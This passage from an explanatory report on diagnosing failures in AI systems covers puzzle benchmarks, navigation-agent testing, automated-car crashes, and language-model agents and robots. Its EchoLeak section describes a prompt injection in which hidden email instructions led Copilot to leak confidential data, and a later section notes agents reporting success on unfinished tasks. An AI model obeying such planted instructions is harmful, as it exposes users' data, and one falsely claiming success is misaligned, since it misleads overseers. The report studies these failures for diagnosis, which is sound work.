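| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05% | 20.13% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62% | 73% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% |

On ACRE, Wang and colleagues also gave the weaker model, LLaVA-1.5, descriptions written by the stronger GPT-4o. Its success rate rose to 82.5%, close to GPT-4o's own 93%. They conclude that perception accounts for most of the difference between the two models.

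The four set-ups don't include the reverse combination, in which GPT-4o would reason from LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, so we can't rule out an order effect like the robot's. If GPT-4o did well even with poor descriptions, its advantage in reasoning would matter too.

They also read the models' written reasoning for 200 puzzles and attributed each failure to the earliest error. They put the share of perceptual failures at about 80%. Their counts for the three sets add up as follows:

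| | Without descriptions | With the model's own descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 80 | 104 |
| Failed, earliest error in perception | 103 | 62 |
| Failed, earliest error in reasoning | 17 | 34 |

The descriptions reduced perceptual failures by 41, but the models solved only 24 more puzzles. The other 17 became reasoning failures, which doubled in number. The original count missed these because it recorded only the earliest error, and when a model misreads the first grid, we can't tell whether it would have found the rule. So although 86% of the original failures (103 of 120) began with perception, better perception alone would have fixed fewer than that. The counts also depend on the models' written reasoning, which doesn't always reflect how they reached their answers.

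Wang and colleagues go further and attribute the improvement from a model's own descriptions "solely" to better perception. They reason that describing the images one by one leaves the rule just as hard to find. But describing a single image can already involve some abstraction, because the describer chooses which features to mention. In one of their example puzzles, a small block in the corner of the grid shows how far to rotate a green shape. The grid can be described in many ways, such as by row, by column or by colour. Someone who writes "a green shape at the top left and a two-by-two block at the bottom right" has already picked out the two objects the rule involves.

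The instructions for the descriptions encouraged this by telling the model to attend to the kinds of feature people notice, such as objects, colours and shapes. Wang and colleagues wrote separate instructions for each set of puzzles. They regard picking out objects as part of perception, and point out that people find the puzzles much harder as lists of numbers than as pictures. That is defensible, but on a stricter view, where perception ends with the colour of each cell, some of the gain belongs to inference.

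The descriptions may also help because the model writes more before it answers. The solver still received the images, so a good result doesn't show that it relied on the descriptions. A better test would compare three texts of similar length: a list of every cell's colour, a description of the objects, and a text with no useful information about the images. If the list of cells helped as much as the description of objects, the gain would be perceptual even on the strict view. If the useless text also helped, much of the gain would have come from the extra writing.

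The low scores no longer reflect what AI can do. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and LLaVA-1.5 from 2023, and later models, such as OpenAI's o3, have scored far above GPT-4o on ARC-AGI-1, the full-size relative of Mini-ARC. Because the puzzles differ, we can't infer from those results what a current model would score on Mini-ARC, or whether perception would still cause most of its failures. The analysis would have to be repeated before the 80% figure could be applied to newer models.

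### Finding the correction that would have saved the run

A robot or software agent goes through the stages many times in one task, so an investigator also has to find out when the failure became likely. The *decisive error* is the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes CanTest, a program that looks for this error in navigation agents, which follow instructions such as "walk from the kitchen to the living room" in simulated homes.

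CanTest checks four capabilities at each moment of a run:

| Capability | What CanTest compares |
|---|---|
| Perception | The objects the agent reports, with those an image-labelling model finds |
| Memory | What the agent recalls, with a record of what was visible earlier |
| Planning | The agent's route, with the route of an expert program that has the full map |
| Decision | The agent's action, with the action its own plan called for |

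Many of the errors CanTest finds are harmless. For example, an agent may mislabel a lamp and still reach the bedroom. To test whether an error mattered, CanTest goes back to the moment the error occurred, replaces the faulty output with the expected one and lets the agent continue. If the agent now reaches its goal, the error helped cause the failure. If correcting any one of several errors would have led to success, CanTest attributes the failure to the earliest of them.

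Chen and colleagues tested three agents, ApexNav, MGDM and Mem2Ego. CanTest also writes new instructions that are likely to make an agent fail, and it found 23% to 34% more failures than the best of three other testing methods. For ApexNav, it attributed an average of 72 failures to perception, 66 to memory, 52 to planning and 60 to decision. These counts don't show how often each kind of failure would happen in ordinary use, because CanTest is designed to search less for a kind of failure once it has found many examples, which evens out the numbers.

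To check the expected outputs, Chen and colleagues used them to repair the failures CanTest had found. This worked in 81% to 97% of cases, depending on the agent and the capability. They take the high rates as evidence that the expected outputs are accurate. But CanTest attributes a failure to an error only if correcting it saves the run, so the repairs should work every time. They may fall short because the agents don't behave identically on every run. If so, some failures were attributed to an error only because the rerun happened to succeed. Repeating each run several times, with and without the correction, would show how often the correction makes the difference.

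Correcting one error at a time also misses failures that need two corrections, including at least 18 of the invented robot's runs. If an agent misreads a doorway and later forgets which rooms it has visited, it may reach the bedroom only if both errors are fixed. Such a run has no decisive error by this definition, even though both errors contributed to the failure.

The planning check has a different weakness, because the expert program knows the layout of the whole home and the agent doesn't. Suppose the agent comes to a junction with no evidence about where the bedroom is. It tries the left corridor first, but the bedroom is on the right, and the agent runs out of time. The expert's route would have reached the bedroom in time, so CanTest could record a planning error even though the agent planned well with the evidence it had. To distinguish poor planning from missing evidence, the replacement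 should be the best plan possible given what the agent had observed so far. The decision check already avoids this problem because it compares each action with the agent's own plan.

All of these tests need a known correct output at each stage. Nushi and colleagues paid crowd workers $1,850 to correct the output of all three parts of the captioning system for their 1,000 photos and to judge the results. CanTest gets its correct answers from a simulator, and Chen and colleagues list its reliance on an expert program and a simulated world as a limitation. They suggest that when neither is available, people could label the important objects and check parts of the route. Where no one can supply the correct output, developers can still test a robot's skills separately, though that won't show which skill caused a particular failure.

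The tests also need each stage to have an output that people can read and replace. In an end-to-end network, the stages are functions that may not correspond to separate components, so researchers may not know which edit to the network's activations would count as a correct answer.

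## Diagnosing crashes of automated cars

Investigators can't repeat a crash on a public road, so they have to work from what the car recorded. When the record includes the output of each part of the software, they can often see which part introduced an error and estimate what fixing it would have changed.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The operator behind the wheel was looking down towards her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning blame, published the car's log in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

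| Seconds before impact | What the software did | Where the error lies |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the software labelled her a vehicle | Representation |
| 5.2 | Labelled her "other" and predicted that she would stay where she was | Representation and inference |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", and between predicting no movement and travel along the next lane | Representation and inference |
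| 2.6 to 2.5 | Labelled her a bicycle, predicted no movement, then travel along the next lane | Representation and inference |
| 1.5 | Labelled her "other", partly in the car's lane and not moving, and planned to pass on her right | Representation and inference |
| 1.2 | Labelled her a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and held back the brakes | Mainly choice |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Choice |

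The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The sensors detected the pedestrian when the car was about 350 feet away, and the system reported no sensor failure. The problem was how the software used their data. To forecast an object's path, it combined the object's earlier positions with a goal typical of its kind, such as following the lane for a vehicle. But whenever the software changed an object's label, it discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal and assumed that they would stay still.

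The wrong labels were misrepresentations, and so was the loss of her earlier positions, which resembles the way Gat's robot forgets a wall its sonar has just detected. The forecast that a "bicycle" would follow its lane was reasonable given that label and almost no history, so it wasn't a further error. The forecast that an unknown object would stay still was a further error, because not knowing an object's speed is no reason to conclude that it is zero. The plan to pass on her right would have made sense if she had been standing still, but she was walking in that direction.

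By 1.2 seconds before impact, the label was still wrong, but the software had detected an object in the car's path, which was enough information to act on. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. Uber wanted to avoid violent braking for false alarms, so in an emergency the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If braking within the limits could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the software would only sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to soften the impact.

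The log supports a rough estimate of what each repair would have done alone:

| Single repair | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| Label her "pedestrian" throughout | The software could have forecast her crossing from her observed speed, seconds earlier |
| Keep her earlier positions when the label changed | The software could have forecast her crossing by 2.6 seconds, if it gave her sideways movement enough weight |
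| Give pedestrians the goal of crossing anywhere | None, because the software never labelled her a pedestrian |
| Remove the one-second wait | The alert and the gradual slowdown would have come a second earlier |
| Brake hard even when a crash is unavoidable | Almost none, because only 0.2 seconds remained after the wait |

The car was about 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact. Within Uber's braking limits it needed about 42 metres to stop, ignoring any delay in the brakes, so a correct forecast at that moment would have let it stop in time.

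At 1.2 seconds it was too late to stop within those limits. Even if Uber had removed the wait and also allowed braking to soften a crash, the limit on how fast braking could build up would have left little effect. The speed lost in the time available is

½ × 5 m/s³ × (1.2 s)² = 3.6 m/s ≈ 8 mph

which would have reduced the impact speed to about 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have been about 23 mph. The three settings had to change together to make much difference, like the stages whose gains do not add up.

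A slower car would also have given the woman time to walk out of its path. Volvo simulated the crash with its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off while Uber's software was driving. The system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Across 20 variations in how she walked, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

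Uber also reran the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said the new version labelled her a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This is good evidence that better software could have prevented the crash. But the new version combined all the repairs with other changes, so the rerun doesn't show which repairs were needed.

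### People who cross away from crosswalks

The NTSB found that the software's design did not account for jaywalking. The software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, although if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, it could still predict from their movement that they would cross.

This is an error of inference. Software that labels a person correctly and registers that she is away from a crosswalk has represented her properly, but it errs when it concludes from her location that she will not cross. This error would matter most for someone standing at the kerb, who has no movement from which to forecast anything. The designers caused the error, but it still lies in the software's inference. They had reason to know better, because Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators had reported that people occasionally crossed there, and the operators'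 training covered such crossings.

The missing goal probably mattered less in this crash than the NTSB's wording suggests. The report states that the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian "because she was crossing" where there was no crosswalk. But the report's description of the software connects crosswalks with goals, which the software assigned after it had chosen a label. An engineer could separate the two faults, the wrong label and the missing goal, by simulating a correctly labelled pedestrian at a crosswalk and then away from one. If the software forecasts a crossing only at the crosswalk, the missing goal is at fault.

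The NTSB could not make the same distinction for the woman, because it had a record of her movements but not of what she perceived. She may not have seen the car, may have misjudged its speed, or may have expected it to brake for her.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then moved forward about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause, and published Exponent's review with many passages blacked out (Cruise, 2024).

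The automated car had tracked the woman correctly for over half a minute. Nearly two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the automated car was predicting paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But it checked those paths only for conflict with its own, not with each other. This was an error of inference, because the car had the information it needed to predict the collision but failed to do so.

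After the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the automated car tracked her only intermittently. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before the second impact, and it sent a braking command 0.25 seconds before. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her entirely only by braking when she landed, and that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, puts more weight on the earlier warnings. He argues that a pedestrian stranded in traffic, or struck in the next lane, was enough reason for caution. He also criticises the car for speeding up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still crossing its own lane. The car had correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time, so if speeding up was an error, it was an error in the choice of action.

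The dragging began with a mistake about where the impact had occurred. The collision software located the impact using the object's last tracked position, which it got with the help of lidar (laser scanners). The car's body hid all of the woman except one raised leg from the relevant lidars, and the software concluded that she was at the side of the car when she was in front of it. Given that error, the car followed its rules correctly. They called for an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but for pulling over to the outermost lane after the side collision it had inferred.

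A side camera showed her legs from the impact until the car's final stop, but the collision software did not use those images. The evidence was therefore missing from that software's input, although the car as a whole had received it and either misread or ignored it.

The second error of representation was in the car's map, which mislabelled the edge of the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but the system determined that it still had to move. According to Exponent, correcting either error would probably have kept the car still. Classifying the collision as frontal would have triggered the emergency stop, and a correct map would have shown that the car had nowhere further to go. Exponent calls the side-impact error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. A substitution test would not support that ranking, because either correction alone would probably have prevented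 the movement.

Koopman also faults the car's choice of action. The car started moving about a twentieth of a second after stopping, without waiting for its remote staff, although it had recently tracked a pedestrian who then disappeared. Even a car that really had been hit from the side should not move while a person is unaccounted for. On this view, a better collision detector would have prevented this injury but left the car with a dangerous rule about when to move.

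The car finally stopped partly because of another misreading. The woman's body made one wheel turn differently from the others, and the software treated the mismatch as a fault in the car, which triggered a stop. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) blamed the "Collision Detection Subsystem", which both detected the collision and selected the response. Cruise updated the subsystem and said the car would have stayed still with the update. This doesn't show whether Cruise corrected the detection, the rule for selecting a response, or both.

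### School buses and flooded roads

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped for such buses but drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covered 3,067 vehicles and explained the error unusually clearly.

Waymo's software was designed to keep its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Afterwards, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes inferred that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

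Waymo fixed the behaviour by changing how the car chooses its action, although the change that led to it was in inference. The updated software no longer gives moving out of the way priority over staying stopped for the bus. That priority had not caused this behaviour before August, and the new predictions would have done no harm without it, so Waymo could presumably have fixed the problem by reversing either one. Changing the priority was the sounder repair, because the recall does not establish that the new predictions were false, and even a car that really is in a school bus's way has to stay where it is while children board.

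The same behaviour later had a different explanation. On 12 January 2026, after Waymo had updated its fleet's software in November 2025, one of its cars stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and asked a remote worker whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past with the stop arms still out, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). If this preliminary account holds, the immediate error was in the car's representation of the bus, and it came from the remote worker. The software also had a rule that let the worker's answer override whatever had made the car stop. Someone who only counted illegally passed buses would have concluded that the update had failed.

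A recall report may also not show which stage failed. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing without stopping. That rules out a failure to detect the water, but the software may have underestimated the danger or may have accepted it, as in the braking example. Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars away from faster roads where and when flooding was more likely, which prevents the failure without repairing any stage.

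### When a perceptual error matters

Many of the perceptual errors in these cases had no effect. After the collision in San Francisco, it made no difference whether the software labelled the woman a pedestrian or an unknown object, because its rules were the same for everything except vehicles and other large objects. An error about whether she was in front of the car or at its side caused the dragging.

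Standard scores for object detectors miss this difference. They count how many objects the detector finds and how accurately it places them, so a missed car parked behind a wall can cost as much as a missed child in the road. In 2020, Jonah Philion, Amlan Kar and Sanja Fidler proposed scoring a detector by how much its errors change the planned path. They run a planner once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. For each future moment *t*, the planner gives probabilities for the car's position *xₜ*. The score adds up the differences:

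PKL = Σₜ KL( p(xₜ | true objects) ‖ p(xₜ | detected objects) )

KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when they are the same. For a simplified planner that only chooses between braking and driving on, with invented numbers, the score would behave like this:

| Detector's output | Probability of braking | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 90% | 0 |
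| Misses a car parked behind a wall | 90% | 0 |
| Labels a pedestrian as a cyclist | 85% | 0.01 |
| Misses the pedestrian | 10% | 1.76 |

The score is a substitution test applied to perception across many scenes, and it has the same weakness, in that the result depends on the planner. If a planner never predicts that people at the kerb will cross, removing them from its input may not change its path, and a detector that misses them will score perfectly. The score also measures how much the plan changes rather than how much harm results, so a needless swerve into an empty lane could count for more than a small delay in braking that kills someone.

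More recent benchmarks score the path itself. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao and colleagues, 2025) scores a system's planned path on criteria such as collisions and progress, using recorded scenes and artificial images of the view from nearby positions the car might have reached. This measures consequences more directly, but for the whole system. To learn about perception, an engineer would still have to swap only the detector.

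### Leveson's control loop

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed a method of accident analysis that covers more than the car's software. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which can be a program, a person or an organisation, gives commands to a process and receives feedback from it. It relies on a *process model*, its picture of the process's current state, and a *control algorithm*, its rule for deciding what to do.

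A dangerous command can come from a wrong process model or from a bad rule. In the San Francisco crash, the car's process model wrongly recorded a side impact. Koopman also sees a bad rule in the car's moving off without checking for the missing pedestrian. In Leveson's analysis, investigators also ask why the process model was wrong, which leads them to the feedback the controller should have received.

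For the Tempe crash, the loops would look roughly like this:

| Controller | Its process model | Its rule | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | An object standing still or following the next lane | In an emergency, wait a second, and brake hard only if that would prevent the crash | The woman's earlier positions |
| Operator | Presumably, that the car was coping | Take over when the software cannot cope | Any alert when the software began to suppress braking |
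| Uber's managers | Presumably, that one operator would stay attentive | Use one operator per car, instead of two as before autumn 2017 | Regular checks on what operators were doing |

The second row shows a fault that an analysis of the software's stages would miss. The software withheld braking partly to let the operator act, but did not alert her that it was doing so. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

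Leveson's division is coarser than the three stages. A wrong forecast could count as an error in the process model, since it describes where things will be, or as an error in the rule that uses the model. An investigator who finds an error in the process model would still have to separate what the software perceived from what it inferred.

### What remains in an end-to-end car

If the Tempe car had run on a single network from camera to steering, there would have been no label to switch between "vehicle" and "other". According to the log, the car slowed from about 44 to 39 mph just before the impact, mostly because of a plan, made 3.6 seconds before impact, for a right turn ahead. An end-to-end network might have left investigators only the falling speed, which they could have mistaken for a late reaction to the woman.

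Investigators could still use the recordings to check for missing evidence and failed execution. With the same version of the network, they could also replay the recordings and change one thing at a time. If the network still slowed with the woman erased, it was slowing for something else. If it braked for her once they removed the bicycle, the unusual combination had probably caused the failure. If it braked when they painted a crosswalk on the road, it had probably learned to expect people only at crosswalks. Edited images can disturb a network in unintended ways, so investigators would want to try several versions of each edit.

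The 2026 survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* points out that many systems called "end-to-end" also keep readable intermediate outputs. Cruise's prediction software was a single learned network, yet Exponent could read the paths it predicted for the woman and the Nissan. In a network that drives the whole car, the part that steers may not use such outputs, so investigators would have to alter the network activity that produces them and see whether the steering changes.

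Some newer models also generate explanations of their driving. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, released in 2025, produces a short explanation of its manoeuvre along with the planned path. An explanation such as "slowing for the turn" would have been useful in Tempe, but like any chain of thought, it may leave out what actually caused the manoeuvre.

These diagnoses depend on access to the car's data. Uber gave the NTSB a playback of the sensor data, and Cruise let Exponent spend several days going through the log frame by frame with its own software. For an end-to-end car, investigators would also need the exact version of the network that was driving and a simulator to run it in.

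## Diagnosing failures of language-model agents and robots

When a language-model agent causes harm, much of the evidence is text, including any reasoning it wrote out. Investigators can therefore check the agent's work more directly than they could check that of a car driven by a single network, if someone kept the text and lets them see it.

Ezell and colleagues divide an agent's work into four functions. In *observation*, the agent detects its inputs and gives them suitable attention. In *understanding*, it works out what they mean for the task. In *decision-making*, it considers possible actions and selects one, and in *action execution* it carries it out. Understanding covers inference and part of representation, so an investigator who finds an error there still has to work out which of the two failed.

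To find errors in any of these functions, investigators need the model's reasoning, its responses and actions, and the times and identifiers that link them. To rerun the incident, they also need the exact system version and settings. The table applies this advice to one error of each kind.

| Function | An error listed by Ezell and colleagues | Records that would help to test for it |
|---|---|---|
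| Observation | Failing to notice relevant information | Everything the model received, next to its reasoning and response |
| Understanding | Drawing a conclusion from a false assumption | The reasoning, and a rerun with the assumption corrected |
| Decision-making | Putting the user's request ahead of the developer's instructions | Both sets of instructions, the reasoning, and a list of the available tools |
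| Action execution | Requesting an action in the wrong format | The exact request, the tool's documentation and its error message |

Without a record of the model's full input, an investigator can't tell whether an agent lacked evidence or overlooked it. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer-service agent that looks up a person's past orders before giving advice. The order database limits how many requests it accepts, so the lookup sometimes fails and the agent gives generic advice. The customer sees only the poor advice, but an investigator can check the log to see whether the lookup failed or the agent received the order history and ignored it.

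Public databases of AI incidents rarely contain such records, because they rely on news reports and voluntary submissions. Ezell and colleagues cite a case in which the same vehicle had two accidents with similar injuries, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign. A database without details of the circumstances could attribute both accidents to the same cause.

The companies that run agents may not keep the records for long either. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if they violated its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed with some customers to store nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping full logs for an initial period, and for longer if an incident needs investigation.

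### EchoLeak

In 2025, researchers reported a vulnerability, known as EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. Such an attack is called a *prompt injection*. Microsoft then fixed the vulnerability.

Ezell and colleagues found that public information left two explanations open. Copilot may have mistaken an outsider's hidden commands for the user's own requests, which would be an error of representation. Or it may have identified the commands as malicious and complied anyway, which would be an error of choice.

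To decide between them, investigators would want the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the output and the model's reasoning. The reasoning might not settle the matter, since it often omits what influenced the output. If they had access to the same version of Copilot, they could also rerun the attack with a plain statement that the text came from an unknown outsider. If Copilot then refused, in the original attack it had probably failed to identify where the commands came from. If it still complied, the statement was not enough to stop it, and the developers would have to change how it ranks competing instructions.

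A successful repair would not show which explanation was right, because a filter that removed such emails before the model read them would prevent the leak in both cases. Ezell and colleagues note that Copilot's scaffolding neither caught the malicious input nor blocked the harmful output, and that its design isn't public. They recommend that investigators examine its documentation and the changes Microsoft made, partly to judge whether the repair was adequate.

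### Robots that stop looking too soon

A simulated robot leaves a much fuller record, including the true position of every object. *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder et al., 2026) used this record to classify failures with a program instead of human or AI judges.

General-purpose AI models controlled a robot arm on a wheeled base in simulated kitchens. Each of the ten tasks hid some information the robot needed. In one task, it had to find objects in closed drawers and cabinets. In another, it had to read labels on the undersides of mugs and place each mug on the matching coloured pad, without losing the loose balls inside. At each turn, the model received three camera images and chose a movement. It had up to 200 turns and had to press a Submit button when it judged the task was finished.

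OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, succeeding in 23.2% of its 500 runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 13.8% and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in 12.2%. For these three models, Liu and colleagues examined every requirement that the robot had failed to meet, such as an object that never reached the tray. The program traced the events behind each one to the first error that the robot had not repaired, and gave it one of four labels:

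- *Missing evidence* means that the robot never explored what it needed to, for example because it left a drawer closed.
- *Wrong decision* means that the evidence appeared in the camera images, but the robot acted against it or did nothing about it.
- *Execution failure* means that the robot attempted a suitable action and it went wrong physically, as when the gripper slips off a handle.
- *Side effect* means that an action succeeded but disturbed something the task depended on, and the robot did not put it right.

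If the robot tries to open a drawer and fails, the program records an execution failure, even though the robot never sees the evidence inside. If the robot gives up early, the label depends on whether it had already seen what it needed. Every failed run counts equally, so a run in which the robot never found one object and dropped another counts half towards missing evidence and half towards execution.

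| Share of failures | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | 43% | 43% | 46% |
| Wrong decision | 23% | 31% | 25% |
| Execution failure | 21% | 19% | 18% |
| Side effect | 13% | 7% | 12% |

The models usually lacked the evidence because of their earlier choices about where to look, and seldom because of a poor view of the kitchen. In 27% to 29% of all failures, an object stayed inside a drawer, box or other hiding place that the robot never opened, though the closed hiding place had typically appeared in the images at least five times. LiveGeo's agents similarly missed changes that they had not checked for. Some of the robot's models may also have been too slow. For GPT-6.1 Sol, 19% of failures came from runs that used up all 200 turns, and more than half of those failures involved hiding places it had not opened.

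An experiment by Liu and colleagues supports the missing-evidence label. On four tasks, they varied whether all the objects were visible at the start. When some were out of view or under a cover, missing-evidence failures rose from 0.62 to about 0.9 per run, wrong decisions rose by less than 0.1, and physical failures did not rise. Hiding an object made the robots less likely to find it but had little effect on what they did after finding it.

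Side effects are harder to assign to a stage. If a robot tips a mug to read its label and the balls inside roll onto the floor, it may have failed to foresee the spill, which is an error of inference, or it may have handled the mug clumsily. Liu and colleagues say they cannot tell the two apart from their data. The kitchen had an empty bowl that could have held the balls, but each model used it in only 2 to 8 of its 50 runs with the mugs.

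### Why drawers were harder in isolation

Liu and colleagues also tested physical skills separately. They placed the robot in front of its target, gave it the information that the full task hides, and allowed it 50 turns. This resembles a substitution test, because the robot no longer has to discover anything before it acts.

All three models could pick up an object and place it on a counter in at least 90% of the tests. They often failed to open drawers and cabinets, but did much better at this in the full tasks:

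| Drawers and cabinets opened | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated tests | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Isolated tests in which the gripper touched the handle | 59% | 71% | 40% |
| Full tasks, when the robot tried | 90% | 78% | 75% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that a robot in the middle of a full task has already adapted to its controls, while one in an isolated test has to start from scratch. But part of the difference arises because the full-task figures leave out drawers that the robot never properly tried to open, whereas the isolated figures include every test. The middle row, calculated from their published percentages, makes the comparison fairer. The gap shrinks to 7 points for Opus 5.5 but remains above 30 points for the other two models. With only 20 isolated tests per model, the size of the gap is uncertain.

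Someone who saw only the results of the isolated skill tests would probably blame too many failures on how the robot handles drawers. Those tests also don't explain why Astra succeeded 1.7 times as often as Opus 5.5 in the full tasks, since the two averaged 80% and 81% on the isolated skills.

The result was the opposite for unfamiliar containers. Opus 5.5 opened 90% of them when the instructions explained how they opened, and 45% of those it attempted when it had to find out by trying. Since it could perform the movements, much of the difficulty was in discovering which one to use.

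This difficulty is clearer with boxes locked by a chain of sliding bolts. When a cover hid how the bolts blocked one another, Opus 5.5's success rate fell from 94% to 37% on boxes of similar complexity, while Astra's stayed at about 95%. In 12 of the 26 failures, Opus 5.5 pulled the same blocked bolt three or more times. A bolt that won't move is evidence that something else is holding it, so these failures look like errors of inference. RoboQuest has no separate category for inference errors and counts them as wrong decisions.

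### How the categories change the result

RoboQuest also counts it as a wrong decision if a robot misreads a clearly visible label under a mug. A different scheme counts misread text as a perception error. For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 runs of agents using websites, phones and desktop computers. Human annotators judged whether each run succeeded and tagged the failures with one or more error types.

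*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides agent failures into reasoning, control flow and action. It classes missing information as a reasoning failure if the model makes a bad decision because its input lacked that information. Under this scheme, an agent can reason well from everything it received and still have a "reasoning" failure.

Applied to the same four mistakes, the definitions give different answers:

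| What the agent did | RoboQuest | OSReward | Bi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped before opening the right drawer | Missing evidence | Reasoning and planning | Reasoning or control flow |
| Misread a visible label | Wrong decision | Perception | Reasoning |
| Forgot something it had seen earlier | Wrong decision | Memory | Reasoning |
| Chose the right button or handle and missed it | Execution failure | Action | Action |

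Ezell and colleagues categorize failures in yet another way. They list misinterpreting the user's intentions under decision-making, although an agent that misunderstands a request may choose the best action for the request as it understood it.

These rules affect which problem looks biggest. By RoboQuest's rules, the main cause of GPT-6 Astra's failures is missing evidence, at 43%. OSReward counts stopping too early as an error of reasoning and planning. If RoboQuest had done the same, that category could have included up to 66% of the failures (43% + 23%). If it had grouped missing evidence with misread labels under perception, perception would have accounted for between 43% and 66%. Depending on the rules used, a developer might work on exploration, planning or vision, even though the robot's behaviour is the same in each case.

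The reported share of each type of error also depends on how errors are counted. Annotators tagged 86% of OSReward's failed runs with a reasoning or planning error, but a run could have several tags. If an agent makes a bad plan and then misses a button, OSReward counts both errors in full. RoboQuest would divide the run's weight among the unmet requirements. A scheme that records only the earliest error would count only the bad plan.

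A program can consistently apply a questionable rule. For most RoboQuest tasks, an object or marking counts as seen if at least 150 of its pixels appear in one sufficiently bright image, about the area of a 12-by-12 square in an image 512 pixels wide and high. A model might not be able to read a label that small, and the program would then classify the failure as a wrong decision when the problem was the model's view. A stricter threshold would reclassify some wrong decisions as missing evidence.

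The scaffolding kept only the two most recent sets of images in the model's input, along with the text of the earlier conversation. But under RoboQuest's rules, evidence counts as observed if it appeared at any earlier turn. If the model saw a label at turn 20 and did not write it down, it may no longer have had that evidence at turn 60. A developer could test this by keeping the older images and checking whether the model makes fewer wrong decisions.

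### Finding the step that caused a failure

Agents can produce logs too long for people to read routinely, so researchers have tried to automate failure attribution. The software first has to recognise that a run failed, which is difficult because agents sometimes report success when they have not finished the task. Sun and colleagues tested 27 AI models as judges and found that they accepted such false successes far more often than they rejected real ones. On a set of 284 hard cases, even the best judge was right less than 70% of the time.

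A standard test of the next task, locating the error, is Who&When, which Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. Its name refers to the two questions in the test, which are which agent made the mistake and at which step. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, describe the correct answer as the earliest step whose error ultimately caused the failure. If *e* is that step and *ê* is the step that a judge names, the judge's score is

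step accuracy = P(ê = e)

Choosing the earliest error avoids blaming several agents for one fault, but the first visible mistake isn't always decisive. Suppose a team of agents has to book a hotel. At step 2 one agent writes down the wrong date, at step 4 another corrects it, and at step 9 a third books a room that is over budget. The mistake at step 9 is the decisive one, because the team had already corrected the mistake from step 2.

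Bi and colleagues argue that Who&When's labels typically mark the first step where a potential mistake arises, and that capable agents may repair such mistakes later. This would make some labels inconsistent with the definition. Their own method, AgentScope, looks for the error that best explains the bad outcome:

1. It converts the log into a graph. Each point in the graph is one step, with a summary of its purpose, the agent's reasoning and action, and any sign that information was missing. The connections show which steps depend on which.
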